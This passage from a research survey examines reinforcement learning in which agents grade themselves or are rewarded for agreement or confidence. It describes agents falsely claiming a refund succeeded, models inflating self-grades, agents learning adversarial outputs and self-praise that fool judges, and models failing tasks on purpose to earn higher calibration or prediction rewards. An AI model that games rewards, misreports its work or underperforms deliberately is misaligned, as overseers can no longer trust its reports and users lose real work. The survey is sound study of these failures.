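If *p* starts at 10%, the average reward is 0.37. With that as the baseline *b*, *R* − *b* is +0.63 for a false claim and −0.37 for an admission of failure, and both push θ up. The gradient is 0.7 × 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.063. A step size of 10, chosen to make the change visible, moves θ from −2.20 to −1.57 and *p* from 10% to 17%.

| Step | False claims after a failure | Average reward | Refunds issued | Extra reward per extra refund |
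|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 0.37 | 30% | 0.90 |
| 1 | 17% | 0.42 | 30% | 0.83 |
| 2 | 36% | 0.55 | 30% | 0.64 |
| 3 | 74% | 0.82 | 30% | 0.26 |

The average reward more than doubles while customers receive no more refunds than before. The calculation holds the agent's skill fixed, assuming that changing one sentence is much easier than learning to find the right booking.

The last column shows what would happen if skill could improve too. Turning one failure into a success adds 1 − *p* to the reward on average, because the agent would have earned *p* from that failure anyway. The message design therefore rewards better work at the start, but only because the agent still admits most failures. This incentive shrinks as false claims become more common, and it reaches zero when *p* reaches 1.

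The gradient is also zero if *p* is exactly 0, because an agent that never makes a false claim is never rewarded for one. The error rates in the previous section suggest that few current agents start training at *p* = 0.

### Training with and without control over the grade

Africa and Ting tested the prediction on two language models, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B. The models classified film reviews as positive or negative, solved single-digit arithmetic problems, and summarised news articles in one sentence. An external score measured the quality of each answer. For summaries, this score was ROUGE, which measures how much wording a summary shares with a reference summary.

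Each model trained for 500 rounds on 100 examples per task, under three conditions:

- **Control**: the model writes an answer and earns the external score.
- **Honest**: the model writes an answer and then grades it, but still earns the external score.
- **Selfgrade**: the model receives the same prompts as in Honest, but earns its own grade.

On summarisation, Llama's reward in Selfgrade rose to about 0.95, while its external score was about 0.05. In Control, the reward and the external score were both about 0.20. Grade inflation, the average grade minus the average external score, was about 0.92 in Selfgrade and 0.55 in Honest.

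The Honest condition separates the effect of asking for a grade from the effect of rewarding it. Comparing Selfgrade with Control alone could not do this, because a model may overrate its work even when the grade is not rewarded. This unrewarded overrating is already large, at 0.55, so control over the reward accounts for only the remaining 0.37.

Even that 0.37 is only partly due to higher grades, because inflation also grows when the answers get worse. If the external score in Honest was close to the 0.20 in Control, the average grade in Honest was about 0.75, and the change to Selfgrade raised grades by roughly 0.20 and lowered the external score by roughly 0.15. Part of the 0.55 may also come from the choice of score. A good summary can use different words from the reference, so a grade of 0.75 for a ROUGE score of 0.20 is not necessarily overconfident.

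Quality could fall because each update applied to both the answer and the grade. When a model happened to give a poor summary a high grade, training reinforced both the summary and the grade. Once nearly every answer earned a top grade, the reward did not distinguish good summaries from bad ones.

Inflation in Selfgrade was much lower on film reviews, at about 0.20. Africa and Ting suggest that honest work has a lower expected reward on ambiguous tasks, which makes a guaranteed top grade attractive earlier in training. The experiment did not test this hypothesis separately. Another, simpler reason is that grades cannot exceed 1, so inflation cannot exceed 1 minus accuracy. Mistral's accuracy on arithmetic stayed at 0.75 while it inflated its grades, so its inflation there could be at most 0.25.

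In *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, Zhou (2026) derives the same ceiling for models trained on their own verdicts. In one experiment, Qwen3-4B solved grade-school mathematics problems, judged its solutions without a reference answer, and learned to prefer the ones it had accepted. When instructions prevented it from reasoning at length, it solved about 20% of the problems. The share of solutions it accepted rose from 72% to 94%, but its accuracy did not improve, so the gap between the two reached 0.74 out of a possible 0.79. In a separate run where the model could reason at length and started at 84% accuracy, the gap was only 0.09.

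The results from Africa and Ting cover two small models, short tasks and the simplest possible manipulation. Zhou found the same pattern in models of up to 14 billion parameters, though not in every run. When Gemma-3-12B trained on its own verdicts, its pass rate rose significantly in only three of five runs. Both studies used models far smaller than the leading systems of 2026.

### Self-judging that worked

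Simonds, Lopez and colleagues (2025) report a more favourable result in *Self Rewarding Self Improving*, using a method called RLSR, short for reinforcement learning from self reward. They trained Qwen 2.5 7B on Countdown, a puzzle in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target. For example, given 2, 3, 5 and 7, the player can make 19 with 7 × 3 − 2. A second copy of the model marked each solution correct or incorrect, and this verdict was the reward.

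This setup differs from Selfgrade in two ways. The judge was a frozen copy, so training could not make it more lenient, and it received only the text inside the answer tags, so the agent could not persuade it with text outside them. The agent could raise its reward only by writing an answer that the copy would accept.

Simonds and colleagues tried four prompts for the judge. Early in training, the judge rejected nearly all wrong solutions under every prompt. Under the three less explicit prompts, the agent then found wrong answers that the judge accepted, and its reward rose above its true success rate. The most explicit prompt kept working throughout the run. With it, the agent improved by about 20% over its starting performance, much as it did when a program checked the arithmetic.

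Countdown suits this method because a judge only has to evaluate a short expression and compare the result with the target. It also has a formal verifier, so the researchers could see which prompts were failing. In a domain without a verifier, a developer comparing the four prompts early in training would have found little difference between them.

Self-judging also worked on integration problems, where the judge was less reliable. The agent still improved with judge error rates of about 10% in both directions, although the judge gradually accepted more wrong answers. In another run, the model also wrote its own practice problems, and its score on a university integration contest rose by 8% to 43%. The model then stopped improving, probably because the frozen judge limited it.

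Updating the judge along with the agent might raise that limit, but it could also let errors accumulate across rounds. According to *A Cross-Scenario Survey and Analysis of Self-Evolving Multimodal Agents* (2026), reported tests of retrained verifiers for agents that operate websites and graphical interfaces lasted only two or three rounds.

### Whether a better judge is a remedy or a delay

A prompt that the model doesn't exploit in one run may have removed a weakness or only made it harder to find. In *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026) offer a way to think about the difference. They trained a small model on mathematics problems, using rewards from separate judges that could see the correct answer. Some judges still accepted responses that contained no answer, such as a single "{" or the words "Thought process:".

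For each such trick, the researchers calculated its *exposure* before training:

$$\text{exposure}=N\cdot \hat p\cdot \text{FPR}$$

*N* is the number of responses per training step, *p̂* is the share of them that use the trick, and FPR is the false-positive rate, the probability that the judge accepts the trick. Exposure is therefore the number of rewards per step that the trick receives at the start. In all 12 of the main runs where a trick took hold, the first to do so had the highest exposure. The time it took to take hold was roughly inversely proportional to its exposure.

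By this rule, a prompt that makes the judge half as likely to accept a trick roughly doubles the time until the agent exploits it. That delay may be long enough to outlast training, since no trick with an exposure below 1.9 took hold within the 300 steps of a main run. In four runs where Lyu and colleagues used a fixed rule to block one trick outright, the model went on to exploit another.

These experiments made exploitation more likely than usual. The base model used the tricks in only 19 of 174,760 responses, so the researchers first added them to its fine-tuning data. Without this addition, the model exploited nothing within 300 steps. The results therefore show which weakness an agent will find first, but not how soon an ordinary agent would find one.

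A wrong solution that looks right is a greater concern, because weak agents often produce them. Wang (2026), in *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, trained models on grade-school mathematics with rewards from frozen judges that had no reference answers. The table shows a 1.5-billion-parameter model and three judges, all from the Qwen2.5 family. The smallest judge is the same size as the model, so that pairing is close to self-judging.

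| Source of the reward | Answers accepted, start → end | True accuracy, start → end | Steps until half fooled |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B judge | 78% → 99% | 61% → 43% | 21 |
| 3B judge | 69% → 90% | 61% → 59% | 37 |
| 7B judge | 66% → 78% | 61% → 61% | 90 |
| Correct answers | – | 61% → 65% | – |

"Half fooled" means the judge's rate of accepting wrong answers had risen halfway from its starting value to 100%. The larger judges took longer to fool and ended up less badly fooled. But none of them clearly improved accuracy, while a reward based on the correct answers did. The wrong solutions the judges accepted were fluent, and some had only one arithmetic error. In one, every step was right except the last, which added 5, 8 and 28 to get 31 instead of 41.

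Simonds and colleagues had more success with a larger judge. GPT-4o was less sensitive to the wording of its prompt than the 7B judge, and an agent trained on GPT-4o's verdicts improved from 50% to 67% on the integration contest. They leave open whether judges will improve faster than agents get better at exploiting them.

A high score from a second judge is not enough to show that the judge used in training was a sound source of reward. In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026), agents trained against more capable judges, which reasoned step by step, earned high scores from a separate, stronger judge by learning to write adversarial outputs. These outputs also scored well on a public benchmark that uses a model as its judge.

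Zhou provides the strongest evidence that a prompt can do more than delay the problem. Zhou compared two instructions for the same judge on answers from the self-trained model. The judge still accepted 72% of wrong answers when told to recompute the solution independently and reject it when uncertain. It accepted only 1.2% of them when it had to write down its own answer before comparing it with the model's.

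The second instruction works because it changes what the verdict depends on. A judge that assesses a finished solution can accept it because it looks plausible. A judge that has already committed to an answer accepts a wrong one only if it made the same mistake, so

$$\text{FPR}\le 1-\text{the judge's own accuracy}$$

provided that it reaches its answer independently. This judge solved 93% of the problems, which puts the ceiling at 7%. The judge with the first instruction was far above that, so it evidently had not worked independently. When Zhou trained the model with a judge that solved each problem without seeing the model's solution, the judge accepted none of about 380 wrong answers.

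The ceiling is useful only if the judge is good at the task. In these experiments the judge could solve nearly all the problems, while the model in training, which had to answer without long reasoning, solved a fifth. On programming problems, a judge with 1.7 billion parameters became less reliable when it committed to an answer first, because most of its own solutions were wrong. The method also needs answers that a program can match exactly, and it fails where the judge and the agent tend to make the same mistakes. The method prevented inflated verdicts during training but did not raise the model's accuracy.

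### Adding a self-judgment to another reward

Some developers use an agent's judgment of its own work as one part of the reward. *AudioRSI* (2026) trains a model that reasons about sound recordings with

$$R_{\text{total}}=R_{\text{outcome}}+\alpha\,R_{\text{self-critique}}$$

where the first term measures whether the final answer is right. For the second, a copy of the model compares its reasoning on one attempt with its reasoning on others. This lets training distinguish between attempts that the outcome term treats as equal.

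If the self-critique lies between 0 and 1 and α is less than 1, a wrong answer can never receive a higher reward than a right one. But many training methods compare several attempts at the same problem. When all of them fail, the outcome term is the same for each and cancels out, so the self-critique alone determines which failed attempts training reinforces. If the method also rescales the rewards within each group, reducing α does not help. The risk is therefore greatest on problems that the agent cannot yet solve.

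*Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026) describes a related problem in training a model to predict how software environments will respond to an agent. The model could insert praise for its own predictions, which raised the score from a separate judge without making the predictions more accurate. The training method therefore based part of the reward on fixed rules that such praise could not influence, and removed the model's reasoning from the judge's input.

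In *StraTA* (2026), agents working on simulated household and shopping tasks identified their own problematic steps, and these judgments supplied an additional reward. The judgments became more accurate, as measured by their agreement with GPT-5.5, which rose from 72.6% to 90.1% over the first 50 training steps. GPT-5.5 also examined 200 attempts from each environment for signs that agents only appeared to follow their strategy, and the paper concludes that the judgments were reliable in practice. However, both tests relied on another model's opinion, and the self-judgments were never the agents' only source of reward.

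## Using agreement or confidence in place of a grade

Some developers reward an agent for agreement among its answers or for its confidence, instead of asking it for a grade. A confidence reward is high when the agent's network puts most of its probability on a few possible tokens at each step of the answer.

Neither reward needs labels, which are trusted correct answers to the training problems. *Collective Dynamics of Self-Reinforcement* (Ding, 2026) notes that labels are expensive to produce and become harder to obtain as models approach expert ability. Because these rewards don't need labels, developers can even train a model on the test problems they want it to solve, a practice called test-time training. *CoRE* (Mehrish and Vascon, 2026) reports that rewarding the majority answer in this setting raised accuracy by an average of 20.4 percentage points across 42 combinations of model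 and benchmark.

### Why the majority answer is a useful signal

According to *Consensus as Privileged Context for Label-Free Self-Distillation* (2026), taking a majority vote over several of a model's answers to a reasoning problem is more accurate than using a single answer, and it requires no training.

Suppose a problem has two possible answers and the agent gives the right one in 60% of independent attempts. The majority answer from 31 attempts is right 87% of the time. But if the agent is right in only 40% of attempts, the majority answer is right 13% of the time.

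Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning*, separate the two ways a vote can go wrong. The sample may be unrepresentative, so that the winner isn't the answer the model gives most often overall. Or the answer the model gives most often may itself be wrong. With two possible answers, *m* attempts and a probability ρ of the right answer,

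$$P(\text{unrepresentative vote})\le e^{-2m(\rho-1/2)^2}$$

More attempts therefore make an unrepresentative vote less likely, but they also make a wrong majority more certain to win. With ρ at 40%, a vote among 1,000 attempts is almost never right. Wang and colleagues add that a developer generally can't detect a wrong majority without outside information, because it can be just as large as a right one.

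The size of the majority is still some evidence of whether its answer is right. *RESTRAIN* (Yu, Su and colleagues, 2025) sampled 64 answers to each problem in DAPO, a set of about 17,000 competition-style mathematics problems. Larger majorities were right more often, but on many problems a correct answer appeared among the 64 and was not the most common one.

### Training on the majority vote

Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025), in *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, turned the vote into a reward. Each training step works as follows:

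1. Draw 16 problems and let the current model write 32 solutions to each.
2. Extract the final answer from each solution, and skip solutions that have none.
3. Take the most common answer to each problem as if it were correct.
4. Give a solution a reward of 1 if its answer matches the most common one, and 0 otherwise.
5. Update the model once, then start again with the updated model.

This reward depends on the most common answer among the solutions the model has just written. The only input from outside the model is the text of the problems.

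The researchers trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B in this way on three sets of mathematics problems and tested it on contest problems it had not trained on. With each training set, the model's peak accuracy was about twice its accuracy before training. With two of the sets, it matched the peak accuracy of a model trained on correct answers. With DAPO, the hardest set, it improved about as fast at first as the model trained on correct answers and reached 75% of that model's final accuracy.

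Accuracy on the DAPO run peaked after about 400 to 600 steps and then collapsed, while the reward suddenly rose. When Shafayat and colleagues read the outputs, they found essentially random text followed by the same final answer, almost regardless of the problem.

This can happen because a model that answers "7" to every problem always agrees with itself and earns a reward of 1 on every attempt. *R* − *b* is then always zero, so the collapsed model gets no signal to recover.

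### How a wrong majority grows

A wrong answer can also come to dominate the attempts at a single problem. Suppose the refund agent must work out how much an airline owes a customer. It answers $120, which is wrong, in 40% of its attempts, the correct $90 in 35%, and $60 in 25%.

Hwang and Hwang (2026), in *When Does Exploration Prevent Collapse?*, analyse an agreement reward that equals the probability that another attempt gives the same answer. The reward for answer *i* is therefore its own probability *pᵢ*. The baseline is the average reward, which is the sum of the squared probabilities:

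$$A_i=p_i-\sum_j p_j^2,\qquad \sum_j p_j^2=0.40^2+0.35^2+0.25^2=0.345$$

*A* is the advantage, the amount by which a reward exceeds the baseline. It is 0.055 for $120, 0.005 for $90 and −0.095 for $60. Training initially favors both leading answers, but it favors $120, the wrong one, eleven times as strongly as $90.

In the table, each update multiplies an answer's probability by *e* to the power of twice its advantage, then rescales the probabilities to sum to 1.

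| Updates | $120 (wrong) | $90 (right) | $60 (wrong) | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 40% | 35% | 25% | 0.35 |
| 1 | 44% | 35% | 21% | 0.36 |
| 2 | 51% | 34% | 15% | 0.40 |
| 4 | 78% | 18% | 4% | 0.64 |
| 6 | 99% | 1% | 0% | 0.97 |

As $120 becomes more common, the baseline rises above the reward for $90, and training starts to make $90, the right answer, less likely. The average reward still rises steadily, so a developer who watched only that would think the model was improving.

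He, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, call this process sharpening. They prove that a model trained on majority votes converges to its initial majority answer if that answer keeps winning the vote and every update makes it more likely. They also trained a small model on 25 mathematics problems, one at a time, with a confidence reward. In 22 cases, training only strengthened the model's initial preference, whether it was right or wrong. In the other three, the preferred answer changed from right to wrong or the reverse.

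### What exploration can and cannot fix

An obvious remedy is exploration, which here means any addition to the reward or the training objective that keeps the answers spread out. Hwang and Hwang calculated how strong it has to be. In one version, training also pulls the model, with strength *c*, towards giving all *n* possible answers equally often. The outcome depends on *c*:

- **Below 1/*n***, the model almost always commits to the answer that led at the start.
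- **Above *n*/(4(*n* − 1))**, it ends up giving every answer equally often.
- **In between**, the result depends on how strongly it favored the leader at the start.

For the three refund amounts, these boundaries are 0.333 and 0.375. If the pull is below 0.333, the agent ends up with $120. If it is above 0.375, each amount ends up at 33%, so the right amount falls slightly from the 35% it had before training.

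No value of *c* makes $90 overtake $120. The two answers would first have to become equally likely, and from then on a method that treats all answers alike would change both by the same amount, so they would stay equal. Hwang and Hwang prove this for a single problem. When a model trains on many problems at once, updates for one can change the order of answers on another, but nothing directs that change towards the correct answer. Correcting a wrong majority requires a signal that distinguishes right answers from wrong ones, such as a verifier's grade.

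A bonus for rare answers interferes less with the model's preferences. Suppose the model writes *G* solutions, and a solution whose answer appears *N* times receives an extra *c* log(*G*/*N*). Just before collapse, *G* − 1 solutions agree and one differs. The odd one out misses the agreement reward of 1 but gets a larger bonus, and it comes out ahead if

$$c\log G-c\log\frac{G}{G-1}=c\log(G-1)>1$$

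With eight solutions, *c* must exceed 0.51. Many training methods divide the rewards for each problem by their standard deviation, and a bonus added after that division must be two to three times as large.

Hwang and Hwang tested a bonus with *c* = 0.6 on Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, using 128 problems chosen so that half the initial majority answers were wrong. After 200 steps without the bonus, the model had settled on one answer to 66–79% of the problems it was undecided about at the start. With the bonus, the share was below 2%.

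| Training | Right on a single attempt | Right at least once in 32 | Right when a separate model picks from 32 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 35.4% | – | 60.3% |
| Majority vote | 48.1% | 56.1% | 52.6% |
| Majority vote with bonus | 36.5% | 71.0% | 56.9% |

With the bonus, the model kept producing right answers, but the bonus also removed nearly all of the improvement on single attempts. The last column gives the results when a separate model, trained to score reasoning steps, chose among the answers. Those results were best for the untrained model, so on these deliberately difficult problems, a developer who had a scoring model would have done better to skip the label-free training.

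### Confidence as the reward

The strongest case for a confidence reward comes from Zhao, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Reason without External Rewards*. Their method, Intuitor, rewards *self-certainty*. At every token, a language model assigns a probability to each entry in its vocabulary. Self-certainty measures how far this distribution is from the uniform distribution *U*, which gives every entry the same probability, and averages the result over the *T* tokens of a response:

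$$\text{self-certainty}=\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(U\,\|\,\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid s_t)\big)$$

*D*_KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much two distributions differ. The table shows results for Qwen2.5-3B after training on 7,500 mathematics problems.

| Reward | Grade-school mathematics (GSM8K) | Harder mathematics (MATH500) | Programming (LiveCodeBench) |
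|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 67.3% | 54.4% | 9.3% |
| Correct answers | 82.6% | 63.6% | 8.5% |
| Majority vote | 82.0% | 63.6% | 8.6% |
| Self-certainty | 79.2% | 61.2% | 15.3% |

Rewarding self-certainty worked nearly as well in mathematics as rewarding correct answers, and only the model trained on self-certainty improved at programming. Part of such gains can come from learning to produce a readable answer. A smaller model in the same study often answered chat-style prompts with repetitive nonsense and scored 0.2% on GSM8K. After training on self-certainty, it scored 71.1%.

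Zhao and colleagues also compared computing the confidence score with a frozen copy of the original model and with the current model, which changed as training went on. With the frozen copy, the agent learned after about 100 steps to append a second, already solved problem to its response, which raised the average confidence. Responses became much longer, and accuracy collapsed. With the current model, the agent did not learn to do this, and training remained stable.

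This seems to conflict with a result from Shafayat and colleagues. They had the untrained model vote once on every problem, stored the winning answers, and trained on those fixed answers. The run was more stable than one with fresh votes and about as accurate.

The difference arises because the frozen confidence scorer reads the whole response, so the agent can raise the score by adding text. By contrast, the agent can match a stored answer only by giving that answer. The stored answers still contain the original model's errors, but training can't change them.

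In one version of *Co-rewarding* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2025), a slowly updated copy of the model supplies the votes. In another, the majority answer to a rephrased question serves as the label for the original, and vice versa. Both make it harder for a model to earn rewards by repeating the same wrong answer, though the votes still come from the model or its copy.

### Longer runs

The stability Zhao and colleagues observed does not seem to last in longer runs. When He and colleagues compared five self-derived rewards on DAPO with a small model, Qwen3-1.7B-Base, tuning the settings for each, accuracy rose and then fell with all five. Self-certainty and majority voting degraded most slowly, which fits the favorable results above. Even with the most stable settings they could find, the model collapsed after about 1,000 steps.

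The other rewards failed sooner and in different ways. One was the probability of the whole response, which is the product of its tokens' probabilities. Every extra token lowers that product, so the model learned to write very short answers. Two rewards based on average uncertainty per token led the model to repeat itself, because repeated text is easy to predict.

*No Free Lunch* (2025) found the same rise and fall on mathematics problems. Early in training, rewarding confidence worked as well as or better than rewarding correct answers, but the model eventually performed worse than it had before training. Models already trained to follow instructions gained little at any stage.

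Two of Intuitor's creators, Xuandong Zhao and Dawn Song, later worked on a programming study with a less favorable result, *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Work for Code Reasoning?* (Jin, Zhao and colleagues, 2026). The researchers trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on 6,753 problems. With one confidence reward, the model scored 16.6% on LiveCodeBench by step 30, slightly above the 15.4% reached at step 100 with a reward from running tests. But scores then stalled or fell with every confidence reward, and with self-certainty the score was down to 9.3% at step 200.

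Training with the confidence rewards went wrong because the model learned to leave out the long reasoning that hard problems need. In the first 100 steps, its responses shrank from about 7,300 tokens to between 731 and 1,049, compared with about 5,300 under the test-based reward. Jin and colleagues recommend getting rewards from tests where possible and using confidence only early in training.

Researchers are still trying to extend the period in which these rewards are useful. *Learning to Reason with Selective Internal Feedback* (2026) rewards a response only if it does well in comparisons of confidence at many tokens, and skips updates that carry little information. Three models kept more of their gains this way, but the training set was small and the experiments did not include large models.

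### Why more problems make collapse more likely

More training data can make a model less reliable under majority-vote training, unlike in most machine learning. He et al. trained the same model for 600 steps on random subsets of DAPO. Training was stable with 32 or 128 problems, but the model collapsed with 512 or more.

Ding attributes this to two competing effects of training. Training on each problem pushes the model towards that problem's majority answer. But all problems share the same network, and some changes to it move every answer in the same direction, for example by making the model more likely to answer with one particular number. In a set of *N* problems, the part of the network specific to one problem gets only 1/*N* of the training signal, while the shared part gets a signal from every problem.

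A larger set therefore leaves each problem undecided for longer, and a small shared bias grows during that time. In Ding's simplest model, with two possible answers and three attempts per vote, the bias grows while the model gives its preferred answer less than about 79% of the time. Once it is more certain than that, the bias shrinks. The model collapses if the set is larger than roughly

$$N_c\approx\frac{2.6}{\lambda^2\,g(a)}$$

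where λ is the strength of the shared influence and *g*(*a*) is a quantity that falls as the model's initial confidence *a* rises. Doubling λ cuts the critical size to about a quarter. In one simulated setting it was 536 problems. Below that size each problem settled on its own majority answer, and above it the reward went to 1 while accuracy fell to chance.

Ding then tested the idea on a small Transformer, the type of network behind language models, which had to decide whether the first three of six digits had a larger sum than the last three. The network never collapsed when it was built so that no change could shift all its answers together, but almost every run collapsed when Ding put a strong shared influence back in.

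A possible fix is to reward the model for balancing its answers across problems. This stopped the Transformer from giving the same answer to every problem, but accuracy still fell to chance because its answers came to follow another pattern unrelated to the task. The theory also explains collapse better than it predicts it. Predictions from the initial network were right in 71% of cases, no better than always predicting collapse. The experiment did not involve a real language model.

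### Comparison with rewards from correct answers

How much a developer loses by training without labels depends on the training problems. Yu and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B-Base on DAPO with several rewards and tested it on four mathematics and two science benchmarks.

| Reward | Average, all six | Average, mathematics only |
|---|---|---|
| No training | 38.0% | 34.3% |
| Majority vote | 42.2% | 40.0% |
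| Stored majority answers | 43.1% | 40.7% |
| RESTRAIN | 51.0% | 46.1% |
| Correct answers | 51.4% | 49.0% |

RESTRAIN, the method that Yu and colleagues propose, achieved nearly all of the overall gain from training with correct answers, while majority voting achieved less than a third. RESTRAIN spreads the reward over all the answers a model gives, giving more to the more frequent ones, and penalises every attempt when agreement is low. It also gives less weight to problems on which the untrained model's answers varied widely.

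The overall average somewhat overstates RESTRAIN's performance, because a very high score on one science benchmark offset lower scores in mathematics. With a second model, OctoThinker Hybrid-8B-Base, RESTRAIN averaged 35.8%, compared with 39.6% for training with correct answers.

The gap was smaller on MATH, an easier training set. When Zhang and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B-Base on it, rewards based on correct answers raised the model's MATH500 score from 72.4% to 82.6%, while majority voting and two confidence rewards raised it to about 80%. On GSM8K, majority voting beat correct answers, 89.8% to 87.3%. One would expect votes to work in these conditions, since the model already gets most of the problems right.

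He and colleagues expect rewards from outside the model to scale further, since a compiler or proof checker does not become less reliable as the model changes. But their own experiment on "external" rewards only weakly supports this, because the model graded its own answers to arithmetic puzzles, which made the reward a self-report.

### When label-free training helps

The model's majority answer should already be right on most problems of the kind it will face, but this matters less for the training problems. He et al. trained a model on 32 problems where nearly every initial majority answer was wrong, and it still improved on two sets of contest problems. Their explanation is that sharpening carries over to other problems and helps wherever the model's majority answer is right.

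Training should also be short or use few problems. Test-time training often meets this condition, since a test may contain only a few dozen problems. When Shafayat and colleagues trained a model on the 30 problems of a single contest, its accuracy levelled off without collapsing.

Someone training on a larger set has to decide when to stop, and can't use the reward to decide because it keeps rising as accuracy falls. Shafayat and colleagues held back 1% of DAPO, about 174 problems with known answers, and stopped when accuracy on them peaked. Accuracy on the other test sets peaked at almost the same step.

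The same labels can show whether the first condition holds. Before training begins, a developer can use 174 labeled problems to estimate how often the majority is right, with a margin of error of about 7 percentage points. Methods without labels are less reliable. Training only on the third of DAPO problems with the strongest agreement delayed the collapse considerably, but the majority can be wrong even when agreement is strong.

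He et al. propose counting the steps until collapse as a label-free measure of how much a model would gain from ordinary reinforcement learning. But they define collapse as the point where the reward almost never matches the reward based on correct answers, so this measure also requires labels.

Using these rewards safely therefore still requires the outside check they were meant to replace. The developer uses the check to choose which version of the model to keep, rather than to reward each attempt. For the refund agent, this requires a few hundred cases with known refund amounts.

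## Making a self-report safe to reward

A designer can safely reward a self-report if the reward depends on how accurate the report is, and never on how favourable it is. The report "refund processed" is then rewarded only when it is true, so the designer needs some evidence from outside the agent to check it.

Leaving the agent's reports out of the reward, as the database design does, is not enough to make them accurate. Africa and Ting's models overrated their summaries even when the grades they gave themselves did not count toward the reward. After training, nobody queries the records after every conversation, so accurate reports become useful for deciding which refunds to double-check.

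### Scoring a stated probability

Suppose the refund agent ends each attempt by stating a probability *q* that the refund went through. A state check then gives the outcome *o*, which is 1 for success and 0 for failure. The Brier reward, which takes its name from a 1950 paper on weather forecasts by Glenn Brier, is −(*q* − *o*)². If the true probability of success is *p*, the expected reward is

$$-p(1-q)^2-(1-p)q^2=-(q-p)^2-p(1-p)$$

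The last term does not depend on the report, so the agent gets the highest average reward by reporting *q* = *p*. Statisticians call a rule with this property a strictly proper scoring rule. At a 30% chance of success, reporting certain success gives an average reward of −0.70, while reporting 0.3 gives −0.21.

The square is essential. If the penalty were the plain distance between *q* and *o*, the expected reward would be −*p* − *q*(1 − 2*p*). An agent with a 30% chance of success would then do best by stating 0.

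The Brier reward has a trap of its own. An accurate report earns −*p*(1 − *p*), which is −0.21 at a 30% chance of success, −0.25 at 50% and 0 at 0%. The agent can therefore improve its reward by making sure that it fails, for example by never calling the refund tool, and truthfully stating 0. Adding the task outcome to the reward removes the trap:

$$R=o-(q-o)^2\qquad \mathbb{E}[R]=p^2-(q-p)^2$$

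An accurate report now earns *p*², which rises with the agent's skill. The table compares the two rewards for the refund agent.

| What the agent does | Brier reward alone | Outcome plus Brier reward |
|---|---|---|
| Tries, and states 1 | −0.70 | −0.40 |
| Tries, and states 0.3 | −0.21 | 0.09 |
| Tries, and states 0 | −0.30 | 0 |
| Fails on purpose, and states 0 | 0 | 0 |

In *Beyond Binary Rewards*, Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025) proposed this combination for training language models and proved that it rewards both choosing the answer most likely to be right and reporting an accurate probability. They trained Qwen2.5-7B on 20,000 questions from HotpotQA, a dataset whose questions require facts from several passages. They removed some of the relevant passages so that the model often had good reason to be unsure.

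Calibration error is the average gap between stated confidence and actual accuracy among answers with similar confidence. It was 0.37 after training on correctness alone and 0.03 after training on the combined reward, while accuracy was almost the same, at 63.0% and 62.1%. On six datasets from other domains, the error was 0.46 with correctness alone and 0.21 with the combined reward. The combined reward therefore improved calibration on unfamiliar questions too, but left a large error. *RL-ARC* (2026) uses the same reward and also asks the model for its confidence in its reasoning.

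### How much weight accuracy can have

If the Brier term has weight *k*, an accurate report earns *p* − *kp*(1 − *p*) on average. When *k* is 2, this is negative for any problem with *p* below 50%, so the model again does better by failing those problems deliberately. To prevent this at every value of *p*, *k* must not exceed 1.

Tan, Lin and colleagues tested this on a 3-billion-parameter model in *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* (2026). The table shows the model's accuracy after training on each reward.

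| Reward | Factual questions, easy | Factual questions, hard | DeepMath, easy | BigMath, hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome only | 62.7% | 21.0% | 53.1% | 32.3% |
| Brier only | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Outcome plus Brier, *k* = 1 | 63.2% | 20.3% | 51.1% | 31.2% |
| Outcome plus Brier, *k* = 2 | 53.0% | 9.6% | 0.0% | 31.9% |

With the Brier reward alone, the model stopped solving problems. Tan and colleagues found that a model that does this may answer "Unknown" with a confidence of 0. With *k* = 2, the model lost more than half its accuracy on hard factual questions but only about a sixth on easy ones, as the theory predicts. On DeepMath, a set of difficult mathematics problems, it stopped attempting solutions altogether. On BigMath, accuracy hardly changed, even on hard problems that the model solved only a third of the time, so training does not always produce this behavior.

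A logarithmic score, which gives ln *q* after a success and ln(1 − *q*) after a failure, also makes the true probability the best report. But its penalties have no limit, so even with 1 added for success, giving up can still score higher than an honest attempt. The refund agent would earn about −0.31 on average for an honest attempt and 0 for giving up. According to Tan and colleagues, giving up earns more under this reward whenever the chance of success is below about 65%.

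Even with *k* = 1, the combined reward rewards a weak agent little for improving. Raising the success rate from 5% to 10% adds 0.05 to the expected reward when it is based on the outcome alone, but only 0.0075 to the expected combined reward, *p*². A weight of 0.5 would raise that gain to about 0.03, and reporting the true probability would still earn the highest expected reward.

The score is also only as reliable as the check that supplies *o*. If the script accepts one-cent refunds, the agent learns to predict the script's output and will report high confidence in refunds that no customer would accept.

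### A prediction reward that ended in failure

An agent may also earn a reward for predicting something other than its own success. Wang (2026), in *The Dark Room in the Reward Channel*, trained agents on ALFWorld, a set of household tasks described in text. At every step the agent predicted features of its next observation, such as the agent's location, and a program checked the prediction against the actual observation. The agent earned a reward whenever its accuracy rose from one step to the next. These rewards totaled at most 0.1 per attempt, while completing the task earned 10.

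The success rate of a 4-billion-parameter model nevertheless fell to zero, while its predictions became almost perfect. The model stayed in predictable situations during each attempt until it reached the 50-step limit. The paper's title refers to an old puzzle about why a creature that wants to avoid surprises doesn't just stay in a dark room. The agent could influence what it predicted, as it could with the Brier reward alone, and failure was easy to predict.

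Such a small reward could do this because the training method divided rewards by their standard deviation, the rescaling described earlier for self-critiques. Whenever every attempt at a task failed, this enlarged the prediction rewards to full size. Reducing the maximum prediction reward from 0.1 to 0.01 changed nothing, because the standard deviation shrank by the same factor.

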